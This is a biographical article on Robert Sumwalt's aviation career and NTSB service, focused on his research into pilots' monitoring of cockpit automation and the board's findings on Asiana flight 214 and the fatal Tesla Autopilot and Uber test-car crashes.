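# Robert Sumwalt: from airline pilot to chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board

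## Airline pilot and researcher on cockpit monitoring, 1981–2006

Robert L. Sumwalt III (born 1956) is an American aviation safety specialist who flew airliners for 24 years. He then served on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, from August 2006 to June 2021, the last four years as chairman. As chairman he led the board meetings on the first fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, and an automated test car run by Uber. In each case the person supervising the automated driving did not watch it closely enough. Sumwalt knew this problem from aviation, having led research for NASA in the 1990s on why airline pilots fail to monitor their automated aircraft. At US Airways he also helped to build a programme to improve pilots' monitoring.

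### The board and the two-pilot cockpit

The NTSB investigates accidents in aviation, railways, highways, shipping and pipelines. Its staff gather the evidence, and its five members vote on a probable cause, the formal statement of why an accident happened, and list any contributing factors. The board also issues safety recommendations, but it cannot make rules, so a recommendation has no effect until a regulator, company or legislature acts on it. That can take a long time. In an interview for Rotor & Wing International's *Drawing Knowledge From Tragedy*, Sumwalt complained that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, had taken 12 years to adopt the board's 2002 proposals on helicopter flights over featureless snow.

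An airliner has two pilots, a captain and a first officer, and either may fly a given leg. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot. The other pilot works the radio, moves the landing gear and flaps on request, and watches the flight path, the automation and the pilot flying. Airlines long called this role the "pilot not flying". It is now called "pilot monitoring", a term also used for the activity itself.

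In a modern cockpit, the autopilot mostly follows a flight management system (FMS), a computer that the pilots program with a route and altitudes. For quick changes, they dial a heading, speed or altitude into a separate panel of knobs, the mode control panel. The autopilot's mode determines which instructions it follows. A crew can enter a correct route in the computer and still drift off it because the autopilot is in "heading" mode, which holds the last compass direction the pilots selected.

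Somebody therefore has to keep checking, but people are bad at checking things that are nearly always right. Automation complacency is reduced watchfulness in a person supervising an automated system that rarely fails. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Reidemar, who later worked with Sumwalt on a guide to monitoring, told an audience that the brain is not really wired to monitor instruments that seldom go wrong.

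Overload can also cause lapses, as Key Dismukes, Grant Young and Sumwalt explained in *ASRS Directline* (1998), NASA ASRS's safety magazine for pilots. People perform practised tasks largely automatically, but new, difficult or critical tasks require conscious effort, which is slow and handles roughly one operation at a time. They gave the example of a skilled driver, who can hold a conversation on a familiar route but, when intending to take a different way home, will miss the turn without conscious supervision. Programming a flight management system (FMS) takes so much conscious effort that a pilot cannot combine it with another task without risking a mistake in one of them.

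### From accident reports to airline safety work

Sumwalt's interest in crashes came before his interest in flying. In *Keynote Address of Robert L. Sumwalt, III*, Sumwalt (2010) recalled hearing on his car radio, at 17, that an aircraft had crashed near the airport in his home town of Columbia, South Carolina. He drove out to find it, slipped under the police tape behind the coroner, and signed up for flying lessons on the way home. At the University of South Carolina, he spent hours reading NTSB accident reports on the floor of the government documents library, "instead of studying whatever I was supposed to be studying".

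Sumwalt graduated in 1979 and became an airline pilot in February 1981, according to the career form he completed for the U.S. Senate (*Senate Hearing 109-1135*). He flew for Piedmont Airlines, which later merged into USAir, renamed US Airways in 1997. His first jet was the Boeing 727. He later flew the Boeing 737, two Fokker types and the Airbus A320, and was an A320 captain by 2002. According to the NTSB, he has more than 14,000 flight hours and experience as an instructor and check airman, a senior pilot who tests other pilots.

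While working as a pilot, Sumwalt had written more than 85 articles and papers by 2006. The early ones explain how to save fuel or report on test flights of new aircraft. From about 1990 he wrote about how crews work, including checklists, callouts, how captains and first officers deal with each other and, above all, keeping to assigned altitudes. The Flight Safety Foundation (1993) reported that USAir crews strayed from their assigned altitudes increasingly often in 1989 and 1990. In response, the airline and the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the pilots' union, developed an altitude awareness programme. Sumwalt gave a conference paper on altitude deviations in 1991 and published a paper on altitude awareness programmes in 1995.

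Sumwalt had been an air safety representative for ALPA since 1987, and that work led him into accident investigation. The NTSB uses a "party system", under which airlines, manufacturers and unions lend experts to an inquiry. Under this system, he took part in the investigations of USAir flight 427, which crashed near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in 1994, and USAir flight 861 near Birmingham, Alabama, in 1998. He also joined the Canadian investigation of Swissair flight 111, which crashed off Nova Scotia in 1998, as an observer.

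From 1997 to 2004 Sumwalt worked in US Airways' flight safety department, where he helped develop training on crew awareness and windshear, the sudden changes of wind that can push an aircraft down near the ground. For the last two of those years he also sat on the team that reviewed data recorded on routine flights. At ALPA he chaired the Human Factors and Training Group from 1998 to 2004, joined the accident investigation board in 2002, and co-founded a programme that supports airline staff after traumatic events.

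### The 1997 study of monitoring errors

Between 1991 and 1999, Sumwalt consulted for NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots, controllers and others send it confidential incident reports, and its staff remove the names before adding the reports to a database. Most of the reports describe flights that ended safely, so they record errors that do not appear in accident files.

An NTSB study published in 1994 had examined 37 airline accidents in which the crew's actions played a part and found inadequate monitoring or challenging in 31 of them. Nobody had written much about how crews could monitor better. Courses in crew resource management, which train pilots to work as a team, taught them to speak up about problems but offered little on how to spot them.

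In 1997 Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues, in *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, tried to fill the gap. They defined a monitoring error as a failure to adequately watch, keep track of or cross-check any of the following:

- the aircraft's trajectory, on the ground or in the air, including its speed and navigation;
- its automation, including FMS entries, panel settings and the active mode;
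- its systems and components, such as fuel or the position of the flaps.

The researchers left out lapses in listening to the radio or to the other pilot, which earlier ASRS work had covered. They took the first 200 reports that met the definition from about 800 filed between February 1992 and February 1996. They filled in a seven-page form for each report, recording how the error began, who noticed it and what resulted.

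Almost all the reports (187) involved the aircraft's trajectory. In 64, the crew had failed to monitor the automation properly, either missing the mode it was in or not catching a wrong selection. One report could fall into several categories. Seventy-six percent of the errors began while the aircraft was climbing, descending, on approach, or in what the team called the cruise-descent transition, the period between receiving clearance to descend and starting the descent.

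One incident shows how an error in that transition arises. Air traffic control cleared a crew to cross a navigation point called RIDGY at 24,000 feet. The pilots set 24,000 in the altitude window of the mode control panel and had the autopilot set to follow the FMS both laterally and vertically. On that kind of aircraft, the number in the window marks where the descent should stop, while the FMS calculates when it should start. The pilots believed they had only to wait, but the aircraft stayed at cruise altitude. The crew had to notice that the descent had not begun, without any sudden movement of a needle to alert them. The reporting pilot admitted, "I failed to monitor the descent."

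Sumwalt and his co-authors proposed a modest remedy for such cases. Before the descent, one pilot tells the other where or when it will begin, for instance at 80 miles from a radio beacon or at 52 minutes past the hour. The second pilot then has a definite point at which to look up and object.

The team also examined what crews were doing when they stopped monitoring. Of the 200 reports, 170 mentioned other flight-related tasks, most often programming the FMS (52 reports). In 36 of those 52, the pilots had some trouble with the programming. Radio calls, checklists and charts were also common. One pilot wrote, "I relied too much on the autopilot," after reading charts during the climb while the aircraft slowed to within a few knots of a stall.

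Earlier work on supervisory control had suggested that monitoring suffers as other tasks pile up, so these results did not surprise the researchers. They were surprised, however, that 40 percent of the reports mentioned at most one other task. Sumwalt and colleagues concluded that monitoring takes constant discipline, whatever the workload. This inference is reasonable but uncertain, because pilots may have been doing tasks that they left out of their short written accounts.

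Boredom, complacency and over-reliance on automation accounted for 24 citations among the contributing factors, slightly fewer than the 27 for fatigue, stress and illness. Judging by these numbers, the typical lapse in the study came from divided attention. A smaller share involved pilots who had little to do and grew complacent because the automation was reliable, the situation closest to that of a driver in a partly automated car.

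The researchers had expected onboard alerts, such as altitude and ground proximity warnings, to catch most of the errors. Among the 187 reports with information on how the error was detected, crews detected it in 100, air traffic control in 84, and onboard alerts in only 23. In 16 reports, more than one of these detected the error at the same time. The figures cover only detected errors, because an error that nobody noticed would not produce a report.

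Errors that began in taxi, take-off or the descent and landing tended to be noticed only in a later phase of flight, a pattern that was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. In reports that gave figures, the aircraft had strayed from its assigned altitude by an average of 1,100 feet, and had flown an average of 11 miles before anyone noticed. In US airspace below 29,000 feet, controllers then kept aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically or 5 miles apart laterally. An average lapse was enough to use up that separation, though few of these incidents ended in damage.

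The percentages come from voluntary ASRS reports, which usually give one person's view and which nobody checks independently. The team's search had also filtered the database before the coding began. Sumwalt and colleagues warned that their sample did not represent all the monitoring errors in the database and could not be used to infer how common such errors are in flying generally. In defence of the sample, they cited the argument that many reporters are unlikely to exaggerate in the same way. That argument supports the existence of the patterns, but it cannot be used to measure the risks. Pilots program the FMS on nearly every flight, and without a count of the times they did so and missed nothing, 52 reports cannot show how much more dangerous the programming makes a flight.

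The study compared the rules of different airlines. One carrier required one pilot to do nothing but monitor and control the aircraft, yet had the same pilot make the FMS entries whenever the autopilot was on. The researchers preferred the procedure at a large international carrier, where the pilot flying called for entries during climbs and descents and the other pilot typed them. Drawing on the psychologist James Reason, they argued that management had to remove such contradictions before it could expect better monitoring from crews. Sumwalt continued to look beyond the person who made an error to the organisation that wrote the rules.

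### Training pilots to watch

US Airways used the findings in an "active monitoring" programme it developed with ALPA. Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes (2002) presented the programme at an international safety seminar in Dublin in *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety*. Ronald Thomas supervised flight training at the airline, and Dismukes was NASA's chief scientist for aerospace human factors.

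They began with four reasons why pilots monitor badly. First, the industry had never made monitoring a primary task. An airline's list of duties for the pilot not flying would typically include the radio, the landing gear and the flight log, but not monitoring. Second, cockpit life punished pilots who put monitoring first. A first officer who watches a complicated taxi route instead of loading the take-off data will delay the departure, and the captain may notice only the delay. Third, people like to finish a job once they have started it, but monitoring means stopping repeatedly to scan the instruments. Fourth, serious errors are rare, which leads to boredom and complacency. This last cause is automation complacency in all but name, but an airline could fix the first two by rewriting its manuals and changing what it rewards.

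US Airways began by revising its manuals. It renamed the "pilot not flying" the "pilot monitoring" so that the title described the job, and it declared monitoring a primary responsibility of both pilots. For entries to the automation, it adopted a four-step rule called CAMI: confirm the entry with the other pilot, activate it, monitor the mode display to check that the aircraft responds as intended, and intervene if it does not. When the workload was high, such as below 10,000 feet, the pilot monitoring would make the entry at the request of the pilot flying. The last two steps would have mattered most at RIDGY because they require the crew to check that the aircraft is doing what they asked.

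The airline also identified "areas of vulnerability", the parts of a flight when a missed error does the most harm. They included taxiing, flight below 10,000 feet, the last 1,000 feet before levelling off, and all of the descent, approach and landing. Crews were to do other work outside these periods, for instance by briefing for the landing before leaving cruise altitude. In the airline's own cockpit observations, crews who briefed after starting down made 1.6 times more errors in the rest of the flight than crews who briefed earlier. This does not prove that early briefing prevents errors, because well-organised crews may both brief earlier and make fewer errors. In quiet cruise flight the two pilots could take turns at monitoring, provided that each told the other when easing off.

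Much of this rested on the 1997 study, one of whose figures the 2002 paper slightly overstated. Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes wrote that 30 percent of the monitoring errors occurred during FMS programming. That figure came from 52 of the 170 reports that mentioned other tasks. The share across all 200 reports is 26 percent.

Simulator training was the most ambitious part. Instructors introduced subtle failures, such as an autopilot that did not level off at the selected altitude or did not pick up a course. Trainees would probably miss the fault in the first session and perhaps in the second, but by the third they usually understood what monitoring required. Instructors were to use these failures sparingly so that trainees would not feel harassed. Pilots also got a simple test to use on regular flights: anyone who kept missing the routine callout 1,000 feet before level-off was probably not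 monitoring well enough.

Sumwalt and his colleagues accepted that "humans are not naturally good monitors", but they argued that pilots need training in monitoring just as they need training to handle an engine failure at take-off. Airlines, they said, had been hoping for good monitoring without ever teaching it.

The paper offered little evidence for this analogy, persuasive as it is. It reported no statistical comparison of monitoring before and after the programme began, only that the airline was exploring ways to make one. The instructors had the impression that trainees improved by the third session, but a trainee who has already met two hidden faults in a simulator has good reason to look for another. On the line, the same pilot may fly for months without seeing one, and the programme had not yet shown whether vigilance learned in the simulator would last that long. Sumwalt and his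 co-authors acknowledged that they did not know, among other things, whether monitoring is one general skill or a separate skill for each task, or whether some pilots are better at it than others.

The method also assumes that its trainees are professionals whose employer can rewrite their procedures, bring them back to the simulator, and put a second trained person beside them to call out a missed altitude. Even under those conditions, Sumwalt and his co-authors thought monitoring needed far more attention than it got. They asked the FAA to strengthen its guidance on crew training, which they felt barely mentioned monitoring.

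### From the airline to the board

In 2003 Sumwalt joined the University of Southern California's Aviation Safety and Security Program, where he was the main instructor in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and procedures. The Flight Safety Foundation gave him its Laura Taber Barbour Award that year. According to the NTSB, he retired from US Airways in 2005. Before his appointment to the board, he managed the corporate flight department of SCANA, an energy company in South Carolina. He told senators in *Senate Hearing 115-222* that he supervised the department's staff and aircraft and led the writing of its first strategic plan and a flight operations manual.

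President George W. Bush nominated Sumwalt to the NTSB in June 2006. Nearly all of Sumwalt's record was in aviation, and he raised this himself at his confirmation hearing in July. He told the U.S. Senate committee that he would not limit his attention to aviation and that travellers deserved safe transport whichever mode they chose. He took office on 21 August 2006 as the board's 37th member, and Bush made him vice chairman for a two-year term.

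## Board member, 2006–2017: monitoring failures in airline accidents

Sumwalt's term as vice chairman ended in 2008, and President Barack Obama reappointed him to the board in 2011. The board's staff run its investigations. A board member goes with the investigators to a major accident and briefs the press there. Months later, at a public meeting, the members question the staff about their draft report before voting on it. A member who disagrees with the majority can add a separate statement. Members also give speeches urging regulators and companies to act on the board's recommendations.

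Sumwalt also worked on accidents outside aviation. He was the board's spokesman at the gas explosion in East Harlem, New York, in March 2014, at the derailment of an Amtrak train in Philadelphia in May 2015, and at a collision between a freight train and a coach at a crossing in Biloxi, Mississippi, in March 2017. The Philadelphia train had entered a 50 mph curve at 106 mph. The board concluded that an emergency involving another train had probably distracted the engineer, much as other tasks had distracted the pilots in Sumwalt's 1997 study.

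### Recommendation A-07-13

On 16 February 2005 a Cessna Citation on a business flight crashed on approach to Pueblo, Colorado, killing eight people. In a November 2012 talk, *Inadequate Monitoring and Cross-checking*, Sumwalt went through the crew's last minute. The pilots had already extended full flaps when one of them began to brief the procedure for abandoning the landing. They discussed whether it called for a left or a right turn. Twenty-five seconds after the briefing began, the aircraft stalled at about 90 knots, 1,500 feet above the ground. Ice on the wings caused it to stall before any warning sounded. US Airways had taught its crews to finish such briefings before they left cruise altitude.

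The board cited the crew's failure to monitor and maintain airspeed and to follow the de-icing procedure in its probable cause. In 2007 it issued recommendation A-07-13, which asked the FAA to require training modules that "teach and emphasize monitoring skills and workload management" and to have pilots practise these skills and demonstrate proficiency in them. The recommendation closely resembles what Sumwalt had advocated at the airline, but he was only one of the members who voted on it.

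The FAA replied that courses in crew resource management already dealt with monitoring and that the existing rules were adequate. In a February 2013 version of the talk, Sumwalt asked why, in that case, such accidents were still happening. The FAA had taken a similar approach after the board's 1994 study of airline accidents, when it added a mention of monitoring to its advice on crew training.

In February 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407 stalled and crashed on approach to Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The board listed the crew's failure to monitor airspeed as a contributing factor. In its report on the crash, the board repeated recommendation A-07-13 and changed its status to "Open—Unacceptable Response". It repeated the recommendation again after a landing in which the captain, who was supposed to be monitoring, took over the reverse thrust levers and did not notice that the speedbrakes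 had not deployed.

Sumwalt added evidence from observers who ride in the cockpit on ordinary flights. In one large archive of these observations, crews had failed to detect about 64 percent of their unintentional errors. At one US airline, better monitoring could have eliminated 19 percent of errors but 69 percent of "undesired states", such as an aircraft off its path or at the wrong speed. The airline's figures depend on a judgement of what a more watchful crew would have done, but the gap between them fits his argument that monitoring matters most for stopping small errors from growing. He wanted the industry to treat monitoring as a "core skill", equal to handling the aircraft.

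### How Asiana flight 214 lost its speed control

On 6 July 2013, five months after the February talk, Asiana Airlines flight 214 struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people aboard the Boeing 777 from Seoul died. The weather was clear and the aircraft had no mechanical fault.

The pilot flying was an experienced Airbus A320 captain in training on the 777, with about 33 hours on the type. The pilot monitoring was his instructor, who was on his first trip as an instructor, and a relief first officer sat behind them. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service. According to NTSB's *Operational Factors*, outside the simulator the trainee had never flown a visual approach in the 777 without that beam, and he felt stressed about it.

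The crew accepted an instruction to hold 180 knots until five miles from the runway, and the aircraft drifted too high. In trying to correct this, they disabled the autothrottle's speed control. An autothrottle moves the engines' thrust levers, normally to hold a speed that the pilots have selected. Lacagnina (2014), in *Mismanaged Descent*, and the NTSB's investigators described the sequence:

1. The trainee set 3,000 feet in the altitude window, ready for a climb in case they had to abandon the landing.
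2. Less than a minute later, and still too high, he selected "flight level change" mode. He expected the engines to go to idle and the aircraft to descend faster. But in this mode the aircraft heads for the selected altitude, which was now above it, so the autothrottle pushed the levers forward to climb.
3. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the levers back to idle. His action put the autothrottle into "HOLD" mode, in which the levers stay where the pilot leaves them and the autothrottle does not control speed.
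4. He called for the flight directors, which display steering guidance to each pilot, to go off. Had both been off at the same moment, the autothrottle would have returned to controlling speed. The instructor switched off the trainee's but left his own on.

At 500 feet the aircraft was flying at its target speed of 137 knots and was only slightly above the correct path. But the speed was falling, the engines were idling, and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700. Asiana's rules required the crew to break off the approach. They continued, as crews do in about 97 percent of unstable approaches, according to industry figures cited by the NTSB. When the aircraft sank below the correct path, the trainee pulled back on the control column, which raised the nose and slowed the aircraft further. At 90 feet and 110 knots the instructor called "speed" and pushed the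 thrust levers forward, too late to avoid the seawall.

The trainee believed that the autothrottle was always working. In a 2023 column for Informa Markets, Sumwalt explained why this was an easy mistake. If a 777 pilot switched the autothrottle off and the speed fell too low, it would "wake up" and add thrust. Instructors had shown the trainee this in the simulator, and it had impressed him. If the autothrottle was on but in HOLD, it would not do this, so a pilot had less protection in HOLD than with the system switched off. In the Airbus the trainee had been flying, pulling back on the controls would also have made the engines add power.

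### Why nobody noticed

The cockpit display highlighted the change to HOLD for ten seconds, but none of the three pilots saw it. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reported the explanation two NTSB investigators, William Bramble and Roger Cox, gave at a safety conference. The trainee had not announced his mode selection, which he made while the instructor was busy with the flaps. Their roles had also blurred because this was a training flight. The instructor started more actions than a monitoring pilot should, and the trainee deferred to him.

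After the speed fell too low, the instructor took about 17 seconds to notice and the trainee at least 24. They were tired and rushing through tasks that their high approach had delayed. They also saw no reason to check the speed, because they believed the autothrottle was controlling it. The feel of the controls gave little warning, because the trainee had not trimmed the aircraft to relieve the force on the column. He was already pulling with 15 to 20 pounds of force and could easily miss an increase of a few pounds.

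In the 1997 study, Sumwalt and his co-authors found many more lapses among busy pilots than among complacent ones. Flight 214 shows how the two causes can combine. A busy pilot has to neglect something, and he neglects what he trusts the automation to handle. Bramble called this pattern pervasive and difficult to eliminate through practice and training. This is a problem for a campaign that relied mainly on training, and it strengthens the case for changing the aircraft as well.

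### Pilots or automation

The NTSB adopted its report, *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, on 24 June 2014. The report gives the probable cause as the crew's mismanagement of the descent, the trainee's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, the crew's inadequate monitoring of airspeed, and their delay in abandoning the landing. Contributing factors include the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot systems, the inadequate descriptions of those systems in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training, the crew's nonstandard communication, the trainee's lack of training in visual approaches, weak supervision by the instructor, and fatigue.

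The Associated Press called naming the automation at all an "unusual step" in Wings Magazine's *Pilot mismanagement cause of Flight 214 crash* (2014). Boeing rejected the finding, saying that the system had worked as designed and had been used for more than 200 million flight hours and 55 million safe landings on several models. Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to monitor airspeed but argued that the autothrottle should have protected them in HOLD mode. KQED reported that American and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem.

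Sumwalt defended the pilots at the board meeting. "I don't happen to believe this accident is about crew competency," he said, as quoted in AIN's *Asiana 214*. He thought that the trainee had expected the aircraft to do something "it was not designed to do", and that his training and unclear documents had encouraged this expectation. The ground instructor who taught the Asiana crew had called the HOLD behaviour an anomaly, although Boeing had designed it that way. FlightGlobal reported that Sumwalt also cited an FAA test pilot who had not understood the feature when flying the similar Boeing 787, and the head of training at a large 777 operator, who did not think it was widely known. Sumwalt later wrote that he had asked the head of training about this himself before the meeting.

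Cox replied that Boeing had used the same logic on all its wide-body aircraft since the early 1980s. The trap seldom led to disaster in that time, but pilots may not have understood it, because a crew that watches its airspeed can fly for years without learning what the autothrottle fails to do in HOLD.

The crew is harder to excuse on other points. Investigators counted 20 to 30 errors in the last 14 miles, and some, such as never using the speed brakes to lose height, had nothing to do with the autothrottle. One ground instructor said he had warned a group of students including the trainee about the exception, although he thought it an anomaly and so is unlikely to have explained it well. Sumwalt himself wrote in 2023 that the captain had "mismanaged the approach". He was arguing that competent pilots could make the same mistakes, so replacing or disciplining this crew would not remove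 the danger.

The members disagreed about the remedy. The staff had found that if a wake-up function had been available in HOLD, it would probably have added power about 20 seconds before impact and might have prevented the crash. Sumwalt wanted the board to recommend that Boeing redesign the function, but by his own account he lost the vote 3–1. *The human must be the boss*, from AOPA, the US association of private pilots and aircraft owners, partly supports his account, as its reporter noticed that the members did not fully agree on how far to go.

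The board settled on less specific measures. It asked Boeing to develop and evaluate changes that would help keep an aircraft from getting too low and slow (Scott and McGinnis, 2014, *U.S. investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash*). It also asked the FAA for better 777 training and a special review of how the aircraft controls its speed (NTSB, 2014, *Safety Recommendation*). All four members, including Sumwalt, agreed with the recommendations to the FAA.

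Sumwalt wrote that Boeing changed the logic a few years later so that the autothrottle wakes up even in HOLD. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024) confirms that Boeing developed a software update for low-speed protection after the accident, but does not confirm the detail about HOLD. The update introduced another fault that could keep the autothrottle from disconnecting when a pilot pushed the levers forward by hand, which left one aircraft too slow during an aborted landing. Boeing had warned in 2014 that changes could have unintended consequences, as this one did. The FAA still kept the added protection and made a corrected version mandatory.

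### The monitoring guide and the FAA's new rule

While the board was investigating flight 214, Sumwalt was working on guidance for airlines. An industry meeting in 2012 had set up the Active Pilot Monitoring Working Group, with members from airlines, pilots' unions, Airbus, NASA and the FAA. Sumwalt joined, as did Dismukes and Thomas, his co-authors from 2002. Steven Dempsey of Delta Air Lines and Helena Reidemar of ALPA led the group. Sumwalt and Reidemar previewed its work at a conference in October 2013, where he said that "failure to monitor is a factor we're seeing over and over" (Jackman, 2013, *Pilot Monitoring*).

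The group published its results in November 2014 as Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014). It confined itself to the aircraft's path and energy, in the air and on the ground, because errors there are the ones that may lead to accidents. It identified six barriers to good monitoring:

- the limits of human attention;
- time pressure;
- the lack of feedback when a pilot's monitoring lapses;
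- the design of cockpit systems and procedures;
- pilots' faulty understanding of autopilot and autothrottle modes;
- a company climate that does not emphasise monitoring.

An airline can do little about the first, but managers or manufacturers can change much of the rest. The guide makes 20 recommendations, which include much of the US Airways programme, such as the "areas of vulnerability". It advises airlines to look for company messages that conflict with monitoring, for instance about punctuality, and to test monitoring, on the grounds that pilots concentrate on what examiners will check.

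The guide draws on the same kind of cockpit observations that Sumwalt had cited. Crews whom observers rated poor or marginal at monitoring mismanaged three times as many errors as crews rated good or outstanding. Some of that difference may arise because crews that monitor well are also better at other tasks. The group based its remedies on expert judgement and on practices already in use at some airlines. In a statement for Flight Safety Foundation (2014), Sumwalt said that poor monitoring had been a factor in 14 major accidents that killed nearly 350 people over two decades, and that training could improve monitoring.

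By then the FAA had partly changed its position. In November 2013 it issued a rule on airline training that covered monitoring. The board's chairman, Deborah Hersman, welcomed the rule but said the board would first study whether it met the open recommendations, according to ISHN's *FAA issues long awaited new pilot training rules*.

In *Examining How Breakdowns in Pilot Monitoring of the Aircraft Flight Path*, Sumwalt, Cross and Lessard (2015) reviewed research on why pilots fail to monitor and analysed accident and incident data. They concluded that such failures can have serious safety consequences, and recommended ways for airlines to put the new federal requirement into practice. Adding accidents to the kind of incident reports used in 1997 tied the argument more closely to actual harm. Sumwalt could also now point to a rule that airlines would have to meet, which he had lacked in 1997.

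That requirement was weaker than A-07-13, in which the board had asked for pilots to demonstrate proficiency in monitoring. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that airlines had to include monitoring in their procedures and in some simulator sessions, but did not have to evaluate how well each pilot did it. Airlines had until 2019 to comply, and the FAA had not yet told them how. Five of the 19 simulator training plans that the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned pilot monitoring. FAA inspectors told the auditors that, apart from listening for callouts, they did not know how to judge whether a pilot was monitoring the aircraft.

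## Chairman, 2017–2021: the Tesla and Uber crash investigations

President Donald Trump nominated Sumwalt as chairman of the NTSB in 2017, and Sumwalt took the oath on 10 August. The chairman presides over the board's meetings and speaks for it before Congress, but has one vote, like any other member. Because the staff draft the reports, Sumwalt's remarks at meetings and hearings are better evidence of his own views than the reports.

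Within five weeks, he led the board's meeting on the first fatal crash of a car under automated control. SAE International, a standards body, defines levels of driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). Tesla's Autopilot is Level 2, or partial driving automation, which the driver must supervise at all times. From Level 3 up, an automated driving system performs the whole driving task within set conditions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal safety standards for vehicles and can compel recalls.

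### Williston, Florida

On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown, aged 40, was travelling in his Tesla Model S on Autopilot near Williston when an oncoming truck turned left across his path. The car ran under the trailer at 74 mph, and the impact sheared off the roof and killed him. Brown had not braked or steered away, and the car's automatic emergency braking had not activated. Fortune's *Tesla's Autopilot Played a 'Major Role' in Fatal 2016 Crash* (2017) reported that the two drivers had at least ten seconds to see and respond to each other.

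The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) identified the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention, which came from relying too much on the automation. Autopilot's design contributed because it let him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

Autopilot monitored the driver by measuring torque, the turning force of a hand on the steering wheel. Brown used Autopilot for 37 minutes of his last trip, and the system detected his hands for only 25 seconds. Torque is a weak measure of attention because driving depends mainly on the eyes. A driver can read a phone with a hand on the wheel, or watch the road with his hands in his lap. The NTSB described an alternative in Cadillac's Super Cruise, which used a small infrared camera on the steering column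 to track the position of the driver's head. A camera cannot show whether a driver who faces the road is thinking about it, but it is a better indication than torque of whether he is watching.

Autopilot also did little to control where Brown used it. Every driving system has an operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed for. Autopilot could not reliably detect crossing traffic, and Tesla advised owners to use it only on limited-access roads, which vehicles join and leave by ramps. Brown was on a highway with ordinary junctions. The car could identify the type of road from GPS and map data, but Autopilot worked wherever it detected adequate lane markings. Tesla later shortened the intervals before its hands-off warnings and made them depend partly on the road, but drivers could still turn Autopilot on outside its design domain.

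The board sent two recommendations to Tesla and five other makers of Level 2 systems:

- H-17-41 asked them to build in safeguards that restrict each system to the conditions for which they designed it.
- H-17-42 asked them to find more effective ways to sense the driver's engagement, and to alert a driver who is not engaged.

A companion recommendation to NHTSA, H-17-38, asked it to develop a way of verifying that manufacturers had installed the safeguards in H-17-41.

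Sumwalt said at the meeting on 12 September 2017 that "system safeguards were lacking". He said Tesla had let Brown use Autopilot outside its intended environment and that the system had given him "far too much leeway" to look away. As with Asiana flight 214, the automation had worked as designed, and Sumwalt again treated the design as part of the problem. Tesla answered that Autopilot "significantly increases safety". Fortune reported that Brown's family denied the car had killed him and argued that zero tolerance for deaths would stop innovation.

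### Tempe, Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an automated driving system still under development. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if needed.

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle and then as several other things, and it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not programmed it to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks, according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019). The software also withheld emergency braking if a collision could no longer be prevented, even though braking might have lessened the impact. Uber had deactivated Volvo's collision warning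 and automatic braking, which could have provided a second defence.

The operator looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, an NTSB engineer said in TTNews' *NTSB Calls Uber's Fatal Crash a Lesson for All Automated Vehicle Testing*. Her final glance began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. Police said she had been streaming a television show on her phone, which company policy forbade.

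The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against automation complacency. The board traced all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture, meaning that leaders and staff did not share a strong enough commitment to putting safety above competing goals. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

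Sumwalt shifted the emphasis from the operator to the company. Opening the meeting on 19 November 2019, he called the failings of both the operator and the driving system "symptoms of a deeper problem", Uber's safety culture. Investigators had found that Uber's testing group had no separate safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager responsible for preventing accidents. Until autumn 2017 Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to follow the car's path on a laptop and record notable events. It then moved the recording to a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The car that hit Herzberg had a camera facing the operator, but Uber waited until after the crash to install a system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor.

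None of this made the operator pick up her phone, and the tablet did not distract her. The board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The company's poor safety culture therefore mainly explains why nobody caught or corrected her inattention. That is still a serious criticism, because the company had removed other safeguards and relied on one person's vigilance as the last one.

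When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It also hired an experienced aviation safety manager, who led work on a safety management system (SMS), a formal process for finding, assessing and reducing an organisation's risks. Sumwalt praised these changes and urged other developers to adopt an SMS without waiting for a crash.

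### The case to the Senate

The next day Sumwalt testified at a hearing that the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Highly Automated Vehicles* (2023). He said that crashes had killed 36,560 people on US roads in 2018, and that human error was behind the large majority of those crashes. He argued that automated driving and collision-avoidance technology could significantly reduce the number of deaths. When the committee's chairman asked whether anyone doubted that a dramatic reduction was coming, the two witnesses from the Department of Transportation said they did not. Sumwalt saw "great promise" but added that "it has to be done properly".

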